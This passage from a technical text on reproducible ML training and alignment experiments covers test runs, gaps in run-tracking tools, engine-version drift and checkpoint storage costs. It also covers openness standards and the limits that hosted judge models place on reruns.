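| Token numbers in the first batch | Data revision, chat template, token limit, data order, number of processes |
| Loss before the first update | Precision, attention kernel, loss averaging |
| First rollouts | Engine version, sampling settings, rollout seeds |
| Scores for 50 saved responses | Reward-model or judge revision, its prompt, its token limit |

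The first two should match exactly on any hardware. The loss should match to within rounding, and the rollouts should match only if the group used a deterministic mode. Checking the first line would have revealed the wrong OLMo 2 branch before any training.

Chang and colleagues used similar tests before their long runs. They ran two of their planned pretraining reruns for 10 steps, compared the starting weights with those of the released models, and confirmed that the test and the real run had identical settings files apart from the name. When they later switched SFT from ZeRO-3 to ZeRO-1, they compared the full argument lists to check that nothing else had changed.

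A twenty-step test can't reveal a problem in the second pass through the data or at the end of the learning-rate schedule. If the group saved the optimizer states, the colleague can start a second short test from a late checkpoint. DataDecide didn't release its optimizer states. Some of its 150- and 300-million-parameter runs continued far beyond their planned length, one of them to 351,260 steps. Their learning rates at earlier steps may have differed from those of the other runs, but Chang and colleagues couldn't check this without the optimizer states.

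### What tracking tools leave out

Most groups already use a tool that records part of a manifest. Hydra builds a program's settings from several files and command-line options. Weights & Biases and MLflow log each run and its results.

| Tool | What it keeps by default | What it misses by default |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra | The combined settings and the command-line changes | Defaults inside other libraries, the code commit, package versions |
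| Weights & Biases | The Git commit, uncommitted changes to tracked files, the command, Python packages, GPU type | New files that nobody added to Git, the image digest, the contents of the data |
| MLflow | The script's name and the Git commit | Uncommitted changes, and any settings that the script doesn't log |

Containers can make the records worse. The pinned Dockerfile in the section on images copies two files but not the Git folder, so a tracking tool inside that container finds no commit to record. The build has to pass the commit to the container, for example as an environment variable.

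Many training scripts also start the tracker only on the first process, so the log won't show a different driver or an older image on another node. All three tools can store extra files, so a group can generate the manifest at start-up and attach it to the run. The program should also block a final run when the code has uncommitted changes, which is simpler than saving a patch and hoping it is complete.

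Even a careful researcher can lose a detail that later matters. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes many runs on one or a few GPUs, mostly with rewards from automatic checks, and links every number to a manifest. One test used speculative decoding, in which a small network proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The main model first accepted 28.3% of the proposals. In a later run with the same two networks and a newer version of SGLang, it accepted 0.05%, with no error message.

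The new version is the obvious explanation, but Verma no longer had all the options used to launch the first run and couldn't tell whether the version or a difference in those options caused the change. This test measured speed, but if a trained model's refusal rate had changed in the same way, a researcher might well have attributed the change to the random seed.

Verma therefore treats every new engine version as a reason to measure again. The book's test for faster sampling methods would also suit a version change. Both engines calculate probabilities for the same responses to between 100 and 500 prompts, and the average KL divergence must stay below 0.05 per token. A compressed 8-bit cache failed the test with an average of 7.61.

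### The cost of keeping records

The manifest takes up a few kilobytes. Rollouts are larger but manageable for short responses. One million summaries of 53 tokens need about 212 MB at four bytes per token, whereas one million responses of 8,000 tokens need 32 GB.

Full checkpoints take the most storage. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the bf16 weights take 2 GB, while the 32-bit copy and Adam's two averages add 12 GB. Saving them can also delay training. Verma reports waits of over 20 minutes when a run writes hundreds of gigabytes to network storage, and recommends saving to a local disk first. A group can keep the full state for a few late checkpoints and only the weights for the rest.

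Chang and colleagues spent 595 of their 11,397 GPU-hours, about 5%, on test runs and on checking their post-training. Jobs that didn't finish took 3%, mostly in those same tests. Verma recommends reserving 20% to 30% for failed runs. The higher figure includes runs that finish but collapse, which are more common in reinforcement learning than in SFT and DPO.

The record also has to cover how the published numbers were produced. In the jailbreak study, a script inserts each measured value into the paper from a results file and stores the commit and program that produced it. If a file is missing or contradicts a statement in the text, the paper doesn't compile. This is probably more than a small project needs, but saving the plotting script and its input files is easy.

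### Private data and hosted models

When a run uses private data, a hash in the manifest lets a colleague with access confirm that they have the same file, but outsiders still can't train on it. The Open Source AI Definition, a 2024 standard from the Open Source Initiative, accepts a description of the data if it would let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system. Hatta notes critics' objection that similar data isn't the original. Such a description may be enough to retest an alignment experiment's conclusion, but it isn't enough to repeat the experiment exactly.

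The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework goes further, requiring raw datasets, intermediate checkpoints and log files at its highest tier. Hatta points out that even a release with all 17 of the framework's components doesn't guarantee identical weights. The Allen Institute comes close to meeting the highest tier. For Tülu 3 it published the data, code, commands and the model after each training stage, and with OLMo 3 it did the same from pretraining through to reinforcement learning. Yet the gaps in DataDecide and OLMo 2, a settings file and the name of a branch, would have taken minutes to fill.

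Judge models that run on a company's servers limit reruns more severely, especially when they take part in training. In one experiment, Oh and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 models both to label response pairs during online DPO and to judge the finished policies. They released their code, training recipes and checkpoints. A manifest could also record the model version, the reasoning effort and every label. But the saved labels apply only to the responses that the policy wrote in the original run. If a rerun produces a different response, that response needs a new label, and the company may have changed or withdrawn the model by then.

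Safety can be another reason to hold something back. Chang and colleagues published their models and the judge's label for every prompt, but left out the responses to the jailbreaks. Anyone who wants to try a more accurate judge has to regenerate the responses from the published models, which would take about 300 GPU-hours for the main set.
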